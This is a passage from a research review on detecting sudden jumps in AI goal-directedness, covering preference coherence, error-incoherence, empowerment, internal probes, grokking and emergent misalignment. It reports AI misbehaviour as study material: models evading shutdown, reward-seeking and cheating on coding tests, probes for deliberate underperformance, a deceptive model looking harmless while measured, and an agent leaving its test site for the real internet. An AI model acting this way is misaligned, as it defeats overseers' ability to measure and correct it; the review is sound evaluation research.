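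Preference cycles can become rarer without a new value system. Suppose a model has one fixed ranking of outcomes and follows it with probability *r* in each comparison. Three outcomes then form a cycle with probability *r*(1 − *r*), which is 0.25 at an *r* of 0.50, 0.09 at 0.90 and just under 0.01 at 0.99. Cycles become rarer here only because the model follows the same ranking more reliably. A logarithmic axis can also make the change look sharper. Mazeika and colleagues plot the logarithm of the cycle probability, so the fall in cycles as *r* rises from 0.99 to 0.999 looks about as large as a fall from 25% to 2.5%.

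Their measure of fit can hide a jump because it turns each preference into a win or loss before computing accuracy. Suppose *r*, the probability that a single answer agrees with the model's ranking, jumps from 0.60 to 0.90, and the researcher collects 101 answers for each pair. The majority answer already agrees with the ranking on about 98% of pairs before the jump, so accuracy can rise by only about 2 percentage points. Scoring the predicted probabilities, for instance with the Brier score, would reveal the change.

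Averaging over 500 outcomes can also hide a jump. If a model suddenly became more consistent about ten of them, such as those concerning its own shutdown, only the 4% of pairs that include one of those ten would be affected. A rise in *r* from 0.60 to 0.90 on those pairs would raise the overall average by about 0.01. If a goal might concern only one topic, the researcher should fit and plot each topic separately.

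The published trend is too coarse to distinguish a jump from a gradual rise. The 23 models come from several families, and many of the plots use accuracy on MMLU, the exam benchmark, as the horizontal axis. Exam accuracy could jump at the same time as consistency, which would hide the jump in these plots. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to repeat the whole procedure on checkpoints from one training run.

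### Do the preferences mean anything?

Critics have focused on the forced choice. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. They also asked five leading models survey questions about values, changing only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

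*Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their preferences. Between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral, so forced choices had hidden a great deal of indifference.

*Utility Engineering* partly addresses this objection by presenting each pair of options in both orders. If an indifferent model always picks option A, each outcome gets half of the choices, and the fitted utility model treats the two as equally good. But this works only if the model breaks ties by position. A model that breaks ties by choosing the longer description would look perfectly consistent, with no cycles. If it later acquired real preferences, its consistency might not change, which would hide the transition. Allowing neutral answers and plotting their share at each checkpoint would help to reveal it.

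Later studies suggest that coherence within one type of question is common but does not guarantee much else. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, covering religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. The study then used the rankings in behavioural experiments and found that the preferences failed to act as incentives. This is a serious problem for using the score to measure goal-directedness, which requires a system to use its abilities to pursue an outcome.

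Scores in the same results are already close to the maximum. Qwen3.5-9B reached 93.6%, slightly above the 93.4% of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Any transition in this kind of consistency must have happened in smaller models or at earlier checkpoints.

Checking whether a model's answers agree across different types of question is a stricter test than checking them within one type. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) had models judge flights, flats and hotel rooms on behalf of a user who had described what they wanted. It found that no single utility function, measured in dollars, could reproduce the answers to several types of question. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites work by Yamin and colleagues that compared models' stated preferences with those implied by their choices and found only moderate internal coherence. Agreement between question types is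 more promising for detecting a transition than the fit within one type, because scores have more room to rise and are harder to raise with a simple rule such as preferring longer descriptions.

### Consistency of errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They split a model's error on a question into two parts:

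error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction. In most experiments, the team took at least 30 samples per question from a fixed model, so the variance reflects sampling seeds and, on some tests, different examples in the prompt, but not differences between training runs.

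The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety-related behaviour such as accepting disconnection. Errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or acted. This also held when the team compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though both had similar accuracy.

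Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model in the comparison, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Averaging over all the questions would partly cancel these trends.

In another experiment, small networks learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks came closer to the target, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so their remaining errors were more incoherent.

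Error-incoherence, the ratio of variance to total error, can rise even when neither variance nor squared bias does. Suppose variance stays at 0.03 while squared bias falls from 0.09 to 0.01. Total error falls from 0.12 to 0.04, but error-incoherence rises from 0.25 to 0.75. A researcher who plotted only the ratio would report a large jump in incoherence, although the model's answers vary as much as before.

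For the invented agent, error-incoherence can rise because the agent pursues its goal more reliably. If a right action counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, squared bias is (1 − *q*)² and variance is *q*(1 − *q*). These add up to 1 − *q*, so error-incoherence, which is variance divided by this total, equals *q*. In the jump series, it rises from 0.60 to 0.90 when the agent starts to pursue its goal much more reliably. When *q* is 1, there is no error, so the ratio is undefined.

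Pooling questions creates another false signal. Suppose easy and hard questions are equally common and each have an average error of 0.20. Error-incoherence is 0.2 on the easy questions and 0.6 on the hard ones, so the pooled error-incoherence is 0.40. If the error on easy questions falls to 0.02 and nothing else changes, the pooled score rises to 0.56, because most of the remaining errors come from hard questions.

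The researcher should plot squared bias, variance and total error separately for each level of difficulty. If a hypothetical agent went from choosing randomly between two actions to taking the right one only 5% of the time, squared bias would rise from 0.25 to 0.90 while variance fell from 0.25 to 0.05. A coherent rival goal would produce this pattern, but so would a consistent misunderstanding of the task. The researcher would therefore still have to check that the agent knew which action was right.

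### The dispute over "incoherence"

RobertM's blog post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) criticised the definition of incoherence and the conclusions that Hägele and colleagues drew from it. Under this definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever fails, while a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that coherence stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments, and that bias from a lack of ability is not evidence of what a model is inclined to do. One commenter added that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, which the measure could count as incoherence.

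Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that the ratio describes the makeup of a model's errors rather than how often they happen. On this view, the model with tiny bias is reassuring because it will not pursue a wrong outcome consistently. A scheming model would show bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended. RobertM argued separately that a deceptive model could look "incoherent" but friendly while anyone was measuring it.

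Hägele and colleagues conceded some points about wording. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and they revised their blog post, which now calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein's defence of the ratio as a description of errors is sound, but a ratio that describes only errors leaves out every success, so it cannot show how strongly a system pursues a goal.

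*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about reasoning length, pointing out that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the score mixes at least three kinds of failure with different causes. If so, a jump in the score could come from any of them, and the researcher would have to read the failed attempts to find out which.

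### When greater ability looks like greater coherence

Each of these scores can change because a system has become more skilful. A system that reads better is less likely to misunderstand two descriptions and contradict itself about them. One that navigates better takes fewer wrong turns, so its route is easier to predict from its destination.

The effect is easy to calculate for the earlier agent that always acts on what it knows and guesses when it doesn't know. Its *q* rose from 0.60 to 0.90 when its knowledge jumped. The table gives the largest change between neighbouring checkpoints for this agent and for the two series. For preference cycles, *q* is the probability that the agent follows its ranking in a comparison.

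| Score | Smooth series | Jump series | Jump in knowledge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG per decision | +0.13 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Probability of a preference cycle | −0.04 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Error-incoherence | +0.05 | +0.30 | 0.00 |

MEG and the cycle probability give the same result for a jump in knowledge as for a jump in goal-directedness. Error-incoherence distinguishes the two jumps here because all the mistakes come from guessing, which contributes equally to squared bias and variance however many questions the agent guesses on. But if the agent instead became less prone to slips on every question, error-incoherence would rise from 0.60 to 0.90 whether the cause was better skill or greater goal-directedness.

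The remedy is to hold ability constant. The GD ratio attempts this by dividing by what an agent could achieve. For MEG, the researcher can use a separate test to find the questions the agent can answer, then compute the score on those alone. The agent in the last column would then score 0.69 at both checkpoints. For preferences, the researcher can add factual comparisons in the same format, such as which of two described events would affect more people. If contradictions disappear from both kinds of comparison at the same checkpoint, the model has probably become better at comparing things in general. A jump only in the preferences would be more interesting, though the researcher would still need to test whether the agent acts on them.

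### Empowerment

A measure that needs no named goal can end up tracking capability, as a newer score illustrates. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) measures how much an agent's actions influence the future. Its score, "effective empowerment", is the mutual information between an agent's current action and a later state, given its present state. This is how much better an observer who knows the present state could predict the later one by also knowing the action. It is zero if the agent's actions make no difference.

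Song and colleagues explicitly propose empowerment as a proxy for general capability, and in several settings it works as one. When they tested four models on simulated websites, empowerment and task reward had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the four domains. Removing step-by-step reasoning from agents in a small grid game cut empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, and performance also fell.

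The exceptions show what the score leaves out. On the shopping website, empowerment had no clear relationship with reward, possibly because the hard part was reasoning about prices. In simulated customer service for a retailer, the smallest models scored highest because they invented varied invalid commands and received varied error messages. On a simulated Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B had high empowerment but poor results, partly because it left the test site for the real internet in 40% of runs.

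Greater goal-directedness can even lower empowerment. Suppose the invented agent always has the same goal, and each of its two actions reliably leads to a different outcome. An agent that chooses at random then has an empowerment of 1 bit, the maximum. In the jump series, empowerment falls from 0.97 to 0.47 bits, because observing an action gives little information when the agent nearly always takes the same one. If the goal instead varies at random between runs, so that each action is right half the time, empowerment stays at 1 bit for every value of *q*.

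The score may be more useful for finding important moments within a run. Song and colleagues hid the login details for a shop's administration page elsewhere on the site. Empowerment rose sharply when an agent entered valid details, but stayed low when the details were invalid. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 tasks when it could remember its previous step, but failed without that memory. If a model learned to log in between two checkpoints, its average empowerment could jump in the same way, even if it pursued its goals no harder than before.

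## Using probes of internal goal representations

A jump in behaviour can have several internal causes, which behavioural tests alone often cannot distinguish. Researchers can look inside the model with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the location of a goal, from the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text). Probing many checkpoints could show whether a representation of a goal forms gradually or suddenly. However, a probe's score can also jump when the representation has only changed format, or stay level when the model starts to use information it already had.

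### What a probe's accuracy means

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on inputs with known labels, records the activations at a chosen layer and token, and fits a classifier that predicts the labels from the activations. A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the activations *h* plus a bias, *Wh* + *b*, and picks the highest-scoring label. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, which can also use nonlinear combinations of activations.

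A probe's high accuracy on new inputs shows that the label is decodable, or recoverable from the activations, but the model may not use this information. Barez and colleagues recommend also training the probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy on them, because a powerful probe can score well by memorising. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 of 1,272 nonlinear probes fitted their training data well, but 426 of those had only memorised it and failed on new inputs.

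### An agent in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines probes with tests of behaviour. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square in as few moves as possible. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which had 7 to 15 squares per side and ranged from open floor to mazes.

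The agent's share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent was not relying on a habit such as always moving right.

The team then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the team removed the door, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. Few of its moves were suboptimal, but 75% of the suboptimal ones went towards the key. On another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Their prompt may have contributed, since it stressed that the agent must pick up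 the key before opening a door.

The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs with the useless key and no door, so its success rate barely reflected the distraction. A researcher looking for a transition could plot how often the agent picks up a useless key at each training checkpoint, because that rate could fall abruptly while success stays near 100%.

### Reading the agent's map

The researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the agent began to reason. They gave a probe these activations and the coordinates of one square, and trained it to classify the square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Applying the probe to every square produced a decoded map. A nonlinear probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly, and its accuracy was highest on 11 × 11 grids, at 76%. A linear probe labelled 39% correctly on those grids.

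Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the probe locates the goal, because 119 of the 121 squares contain neither the goal nor the agent. The nonlinear probe labelled the true goal square correctly in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its single best guess was less than two steps from the goal on average, even on the largest grids, so the decoded map showed roughly where the goal was.

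The researchers conclude that the model stores the map in a nonlinear form, but their linear probe was at a disadvantage. The probe adds a score from the activations to a score from the coordinates, so any change in the activations shifts the score for "goal" by the same amount in every square. It therefore can't directly learn that one pattern of activations means the goal is in the top left and another means it is in the bottom right. Training a separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

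Probe results also depend on where in the text the probe is applied. The decoded map's accuracy dropped from 75% before the agent reasoned to 60% afterward, perhaps because the model had shifted to choosing its next move. If later checkpoints settled on a move sooner, a probe at a fixed token could decode a less accurate map even though the agent's knowledge had not declined.

### Failed pursuit or mistaken belief

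An agent that makes a bad move may be pursuing the goal weakly, or it may be mistaken about where the goal is. Judging the move against the map decoded from the agent's activations can help separate these explanations. If the move would be optimal on that map, mistaken belief is the better explanation.

Suppose the invented agent has a belief about which of its two actions serves the goal. The belief is right in a share *m* of trials, and the agent acts on its belief in a share *f*. If whether the agent acts on its belief is independent of whether the belief is right, the agent takes the action that serves the goal in a share *q* = *mf* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*) of trials. A rise in *q* from 0.60 to 0.90 can therefore come from a jump in goal-directedness (*f*) or in knowledge (*m*).

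No probe decodes beliefs perfectly. If a probe is correct on a share *a* of trials, and its errors are unrelated to the agent's actions, the measured share of actions that fit the belief is 0.5 + (2*a* − 1)(*f* − 0.5), where *f* is the true share. The table assumes that *a* is 0.80 in the first two cases and rises from 0.60 to 0.90 in the third.

| Change between checkpoints 5 and 6 | Right actions, *q* | Actions that fit the belief, *f* | Actions that fit the decoded belief |
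|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows its beliefs more often | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.56 → 0.74 |
| The agent's beliefs become more accurate | 0.60 → 0.90 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| Only the probe becomes more accurate | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.58 → 0.82 |

The method distinguishes the first two cases, although probe errors shrink the real jump from 0.30 to 0.18. In the third case, better decoding alone creates a false jump of 0.24. The researcher therefore needs to estimate the probe's accuracy at every checkpoint, for instance by testing it in situations so simple that the agent's belief is hardly in doubt.

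In the grid world, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers take this as evidence that many failures came from inaccurate beliefs rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

That is plausible, but the figure needs a baseline. One or two of the four possible moves usually lead towards the goal, so a map with the goal in an arbitrary place would make a given move look optimal roughly a quarter to half of the time. In mazes, where usually only one move is optimal, 37% of the suboptimal moves fitted the decoded map. A good control would be to test the same moves against maps with equally large errors in random places.

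The true grid also predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did (about 87% versus 82.5%). Moves that did not fit the decoded map were usually correct on the true grid, so the agent seems to have had information that the probe missed. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions makes it easier for any move to fit.

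### Information the agent may not use

The same study tested whether another probe could decode the agent's plans from the activations at three tokens. The probe predicted up to ten future moves at once, so it could not build a plausible route by extending its own earlier guesses. The best version predicted the next move correctly in 66% of cases after the agent had reasoned, compared with 42% before. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7% of cases before the agent had reasoned, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. However, a probe that had only learned which sequences are common would also beat random guessing.

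To test whether the agent acted on the decoded information, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another. They paired runs in which the agent or the goal was in a different place, so that the correct move differed. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once did change it, but only when the patch was applied to the tokens that describe the grid or to the token just before the move.

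The researchers suggest that the information is spread across layers. But replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so the success of this replacement is weak evidence that the model relies on the map decoded at the end of the prompt, which could be a by-product the model doesn't use.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show that a probe can often decode the right answer from a language model even when the model answers incorrectly. They gave models a list of six pairs, each linking an item to a task, and then asked which task belonged to one of the items. In one version of the experiment, the final checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B answered 61% of the questions correctly. On the questions it got wrong, a probe still found the right task 95% of the time, compared with 17% for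 a random guess among the six.

The grid-world probe was trained on the true grid, because nobody can label an agent's beliefs directly, so it may decode the true grid from the activations even when the agent acts on something else. This is a serious problem for judging actions by decoded beliefs. If the decoded belief were always right, the share of actions that fit it would equal *q*, and a jump in the accuracy of the agent's real beliefs would look exactly like a jump in goal-directedness.

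Intervening on a representation at each checkpoint can show whether the model has begun to respond to it. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed Pythia-1.4B's activations towards the right answer on questions it had failed. This corrected 9 of 324 failures at training step 1,000, 239 of 298 at step 8,000 and 241 of 271 at step 143,000. The model's unaided accuracy rose only from 19% to 26% between the first two checkpoints, so its response to the intervention changed well before its behaviour did. Three checkpoints are too few to show whether that change was sudden, and the altered layer also differed between them.

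Another test is to remove information from the activations and check whether behaviour changes. For a probe with direction *w*, the researcher replaces the activations *h* with *h* − (*h* · *w*/‖*w*‖²)*w*, which erases the component along *w*. Barez and colleagues note that unchanged behaviour doesn't prove the information was unused, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

### How probes create and hide jumps

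A linear probe's score can jump when information only changes format. Suppose the invented agent encodes the goal's side in two activations, which have the same sign if the goal is on the left and opposite signs if it is on the right. Neither activation alone indicates the side, so a linear probe scores about 0.50, while a nonlinear probe can score 1.00. If training adds a third activation that gives the side directly, the linear probe's score jumps to 1.00, although the activations contain no more information about the goal than before. Researchers should plot the scores of both kinds of probe. A jump in both is better evidence of new information, while a jump only in the linear probe's score suggests a new format. The new format may still matter, because it may be easier for later layers to use.

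Researchers must also choose whether to retrain the probe at every checkpoint or freeze it. Retraining tests whether the information is decodable at each checkpoint, while freezing tests whether the model still encodes it in the same way. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared the two during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.792 for the retrained probe and to 0.714 for the frozen one. About half of the frozen probe's decline therefore came from the mismatch between an old probe and a changed model.

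In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that the performance of frozen probes on small models fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, even though the information was intact. Applying a linear map plus a constant shift from the new activations to the old ones restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Fitting this map required activations from both checkpoints on the same inputs, but no labels.

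A frozen probe can also make a goal representation appear to emerge. Suppose the invented agent encodes the goal equally strongly at all nine checkpoints, so a fresh probe always scores 0.98, but the direction of the encoding turns by 90 degrees between checkpoints 5 and 6. A probe trained on checkpoint 9 and applied to the earlier ones scores 0.50 up to checkpoint 5 and 0.98 from checkpoint 6. If the direction turns steadily over the whole run instead, accuracy climbs from 0.50 at checkpoint 1 to 0.92 at checkpoint 5 and then levels off, as if the agent had learned about the goal early in training.

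Accuracy can also hide a jump, because it has a ceiling. Suppose the activations for "left" and "right" each lie two standard deviations from the midpoint between them. A linear probe then scores 0.98. If the separation suddenly doubles, accuracy rises by only 0.02. The researcher should therefore plot the separation itself, in standard deviations.

Probes may also respond to what the model has written. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports tests of probes for behaviours such as sycophancy and deliberate underperformance. Removing tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, by 8 to 38 points. If an agent started stating its goal in its reasoning from one checkpoint to the next, the score of a probe on later tokens could jump for that reason alone. Probing before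 the reasoning starts avoids this.

The choice of layer also needs a fixed rule. If the researcher reports the best layer at each checkpoint, a jump may reflect a switch from one layer to another, and choosing the layer by its score on the test data inflates that score. The simplest solution is to use the same layer throughout and plot the others as separate curves in case the information moves.

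### Grokking: gradual inside, sudden outside

The best-understood comparison of internal and behavioural change comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later starts to solve new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network on 30% of the possible pairs of inputs to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They examined the trained network and found that it represents each number as rotations around a circle, at five frequencies, and adds the rotations.

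They then defined two progress measures, which track a mechanism as it develops. "Restricted loss" is the network's error when only the five frequencies remain in its output. "Excluded loss" is its error on the training examples with the five frequencies removed, so it rises as the network relies on them more.

| Epochs (passes through the training data) | What happened inside | Error on new examples |
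|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training examples. | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, as the general method developed. | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The network shed its memorised answers. | Dropped suddenly |

The jump in performance was real, since it appeared in the continuous loss as well as in accuracy. But most of the mechanism behind it had formed gradually over the preceding 8,000 epochs, so a researcher with only test scores would have dated the change far too late.

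Some internal measures changed suddenly. In the last phase, the network's weights shrank sharply and its internal structure became concentrated in a few frequencies. Whether the network's internals changed suddenly therefore depends on the measure. Anyone who claims an internal transition in goal-directedness should say whether the mechanism appeared, took over from another, or lost its competitors.

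Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after reverse-engineering the trained network, and the measures could not predict when the jump would occur. The measures also resemble a probe trained on the last checkpoint, because they are based on the five frequencies in the final network and would miss a different solution that the network used only temporarily. Barez and colleagues add that nobody has shown that quantitative findings from grokking apply to the pre-training of large language models.

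The closest equivalent for goals given in a prompt would start from a known mechanism in a fully trained agent, such as the sub-goal heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues found. A researcher could transplant the heads' output at each training checkpoint and plot how much this raises the log-probability of the transplanted sub-goal.

### The dispute over emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow area, such as risky financial advice, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is the closest case to a sudden change in what a model pursues, and researchers disagree about whether the internal and behavioural changes happen at the same time.

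According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models through a very small adapter, a set of added weights that can shift a layer's output along only one direction. They reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned states, which appeared inside the model as a turn in the path of the adapter's weights. To detect a turn at step *t*, one takes the weights five steps earlier and five steps later, subtracts the weights at *t* from both, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two differences. A straight path gives −1, and a complete reversal gives +1.

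Rao and colleagues applied this measure to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which they trained on bad, good and then bad financial advice, or on good, bad and then good advice. They used both the one-direction adapter and a larger one. At intervals, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another language model judge the answers.

The first round of training on bad advice quickly made the model misaligned. Training on good advice then seemed to realign it after only 40 examples, and more bad advice did not make it misaligned again. This apparent recovery depended largely on answer length, because the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team matched their lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again.

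The adapter's path turned sharply around step 200 of the first round. Rao and colleagues found that the turn did not match the changes in behaviour, and later rounds had many peaks and troughs with no clear relation to alignment. They conclude that the turn is not a reliable sign of misalignment.

Their evidence is weaker on this point than on answer length. As described, the comparison is between the turn in the small adapter and the behaviour of a model with the larger adapter. The measure also spans ten steps, so it could not capture the apparent realignment, which was complete by step 5 of its round. If the plots of the later rounds come from the runs before length matching, the lack of a clear turn in the second round of bad advice fits the behaviour, because the model stayed aligned in those runs.

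### What the judge's cut-offs add

Both sides of the comparison depend on how researchers count misaligned answers. Under the usual rule, which *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes and Rao and colleagues also use, a judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence cut-off excludes gibberish, which might otherwise be mistaken for harmful intent.

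Like other cut-offs on a judge's ratings, the alignment cut-off can make a steady decline look abrupt. It matters less if most answers are either clearly good or clearly bad, and a plot of all the ratings would show whether they are.

The coherence cut-off can make a model seem to recover from misalignment when it has only become less capable. Suppose 40% of answers score below 30 for alignment at each of two checkpoints, but the share of those answers that are coherent drops from 90% to 30%. The reported misalignment rate then falls from 36% to 12%. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the standard evaluation can confuse misalignment with loss of capability, and that its results depend on the questions, judge and thresholds. They tested 8 models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very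 different ways.

Schreiber and Goldstein avoided cut-offs by averaging the judge's ratings and comparing each model with a copy trained on secure code. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task at the last checkpoint before misalignment was detectable. That checkpoint came at step 24 with one training seed of Qwen3-235B and at step 12 with the other, so researchers can't check an internal signature from one run against behaviour from another.

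### What the disagreement shows

Turner and colleagues' finding suggests that an internal turn and a behavioural transition can coincide in some set-ups. The later study gives reason to doubt that the turn is a general marker of such transitions, but it does not show that the original observation was wrong.

A turn in the adapter's path reflects everything the model is learning, including style, length and subject matter. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour in the fine-tuning run that Arnold and Lörch analysed, so a turn could easily come from the other 97%. This would also explain why the gradient norm in that run peaked well before alignment changed fastest.

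A better test would measure the internal signature and the full ratings at the same closely spaced checkpoints, in several runs with different seeds. It would include control runs on good advice of the same length, because a turn that also appears there has nothing to do with misalignment. The researcher would then remove the adapter's contribution along the new direction at each checkpoint. If the harmful answers disappear while the style and coherence of the others stay the same, the direction probably helps cause the misalignment. Testing whether it represents a goal would still require having the model choose between different means to the same harmful outcome.

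## Testing a claimed transition from start to finish

Capability-relative evaluations, coherence tests and internal probes have different weaknesses.

| Property | Capability-relative evaluations | Coherence tests | Internal probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity of the score | Continuous, but unstable when random and full-capability returns are close | Continuous for MEG; accuracy on preferences has a cut-off | Accuracy has a cut-off and a ceiling; the separation between classes is continuous |
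| Resolution | Limited by noisy returns, and by a ceiling for strong models | Poor near chance for MEG, and near the ceiling for preferences | Fine if the researcher retrains or realigns the probe at each checkpoint |
| Usual level of averaging | Many random versions of one task | Many decisions, or hundreds of preference questions | Many inputs, at one layer and token |
| Separation from capability | Built in, but only as good as the subtask tests | None, unless the tester holds ability constant | Partial: can tell a mistaken belief from weak pursuit |
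| Likeliest error | Mistaking a new ability to combine subtasks for greater effort | Mistaking better knowledge for stronger pursuit | Reporting a false jump when a representation changes format |

A capability-relative evaluation is usually the best main measure because it is the only one of the three that directly tests the most obvious rival explanation, a jump in capability. The other two work better as checks.

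### Stating the claim and fixing the analysis

A testable claim about the invented agent is that, on tasks it could already do, *q* rises by at least 0.20 within a single interval of 1,000 training steps. Before testing any checkpoint, the researcher should write down this claim, the rule for locating a break, and the scores, tasks and weights.

Choosing these later can make a change look better supported than it is. In the OLMo-3 tests by Alparslan and colleagues, the rate of behaviour such as evading shutdown was 25% after supervised fine-tuning, peaked at 46% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, and ended at 12%. They then fitted two straight lines that met at step 200 and found a significant decline after it. Because they put the break at the highest point in the data, any upward noise there made the slopes on both sides look steeper. Comparing the first and last checkpoints avoids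 this problem and still shows a significant fall.

The choice of score matters just as much here. Between steps 175 and 200, the share of tasks above the judge's cut-off rose from 34% to 46%, while the judge's mean score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.376 to 0.420. A researcher who could choose between the two measures after seeing the results could report either a jump or a small rise.

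### Planting a known answer

A metric for goal-directedness is hard to validate because nobody knows how goal-directed a new model is. Xu and Rivera acknowledge this problem with their own classifiers, and add that researchers don't agree on a definition. One way around this is to create cases where the answer is known and check whether the metric gives that answer.

Simulated data are the easiest planted cases to produce. The researcher generates random trials from the smooth series and the jump series many times, runs the full analysis on each set, and counts the wrong verdicts. The rule that reports a transition when the observed score rises by at least 0.20 between neighbouring checkpoints raises many false alarms in the smooth series with 30 samples per checkpoint, but few with 200. It catches the real jump about 85% of the time with 30 samples and 99% with 200. The simulations should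 also include the agent whose knowledge jumps while its goal-directedness stays the same. The rule will report a transition for this agent too, so this case tests whether the capability checks work.

Adding known amounts of randomness to a policy gives another planted series. In MacDermott and colleagues' grid world, raising the share of random choices from 10% to 50% in equal steps lowered MEG from 2.4 to 1.5, 0.95, 0.50 and 0.20. MEG fell steadily, as it should, with no false jump. But MEG was only 0.008 at 90% random choices and 0.04 at 60%, so a sudden drop in randomness from 90% to 60% would barely show up.

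Fine-tuned models are a more realistic test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model does what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. They measured reward-seeking by how much the two copies' coding styles differed in the direction of the grader's preferences.

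To check this measure, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. These models exposed a flaw in an early version of the method, which used documents describing only one party's preferences. Each model changed its style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, because it inferred that the party it was trained to please would share those preferences. Using documents that gave two parties conflicting preferences solved most of the problem. On short Python tasks, the revised method identified the right party for all three models. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader.

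Højmark and colleagues attribute that failure to the planted model rather than the metric. Their separate checks support this explanation, since they had shown that this model learned its role least well. Without such checks, either the planting or the metric could explain a failed planted case. The researchers also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

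Researchers can similarly check a coherence test by planting preferences in a model. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) fine-tuned an open model towards preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices between investments then closely matched those levels. A coherence test that recovers such a preference can detect a stable ranking of options, but this doesn't show that it can detect effort towards a goal.

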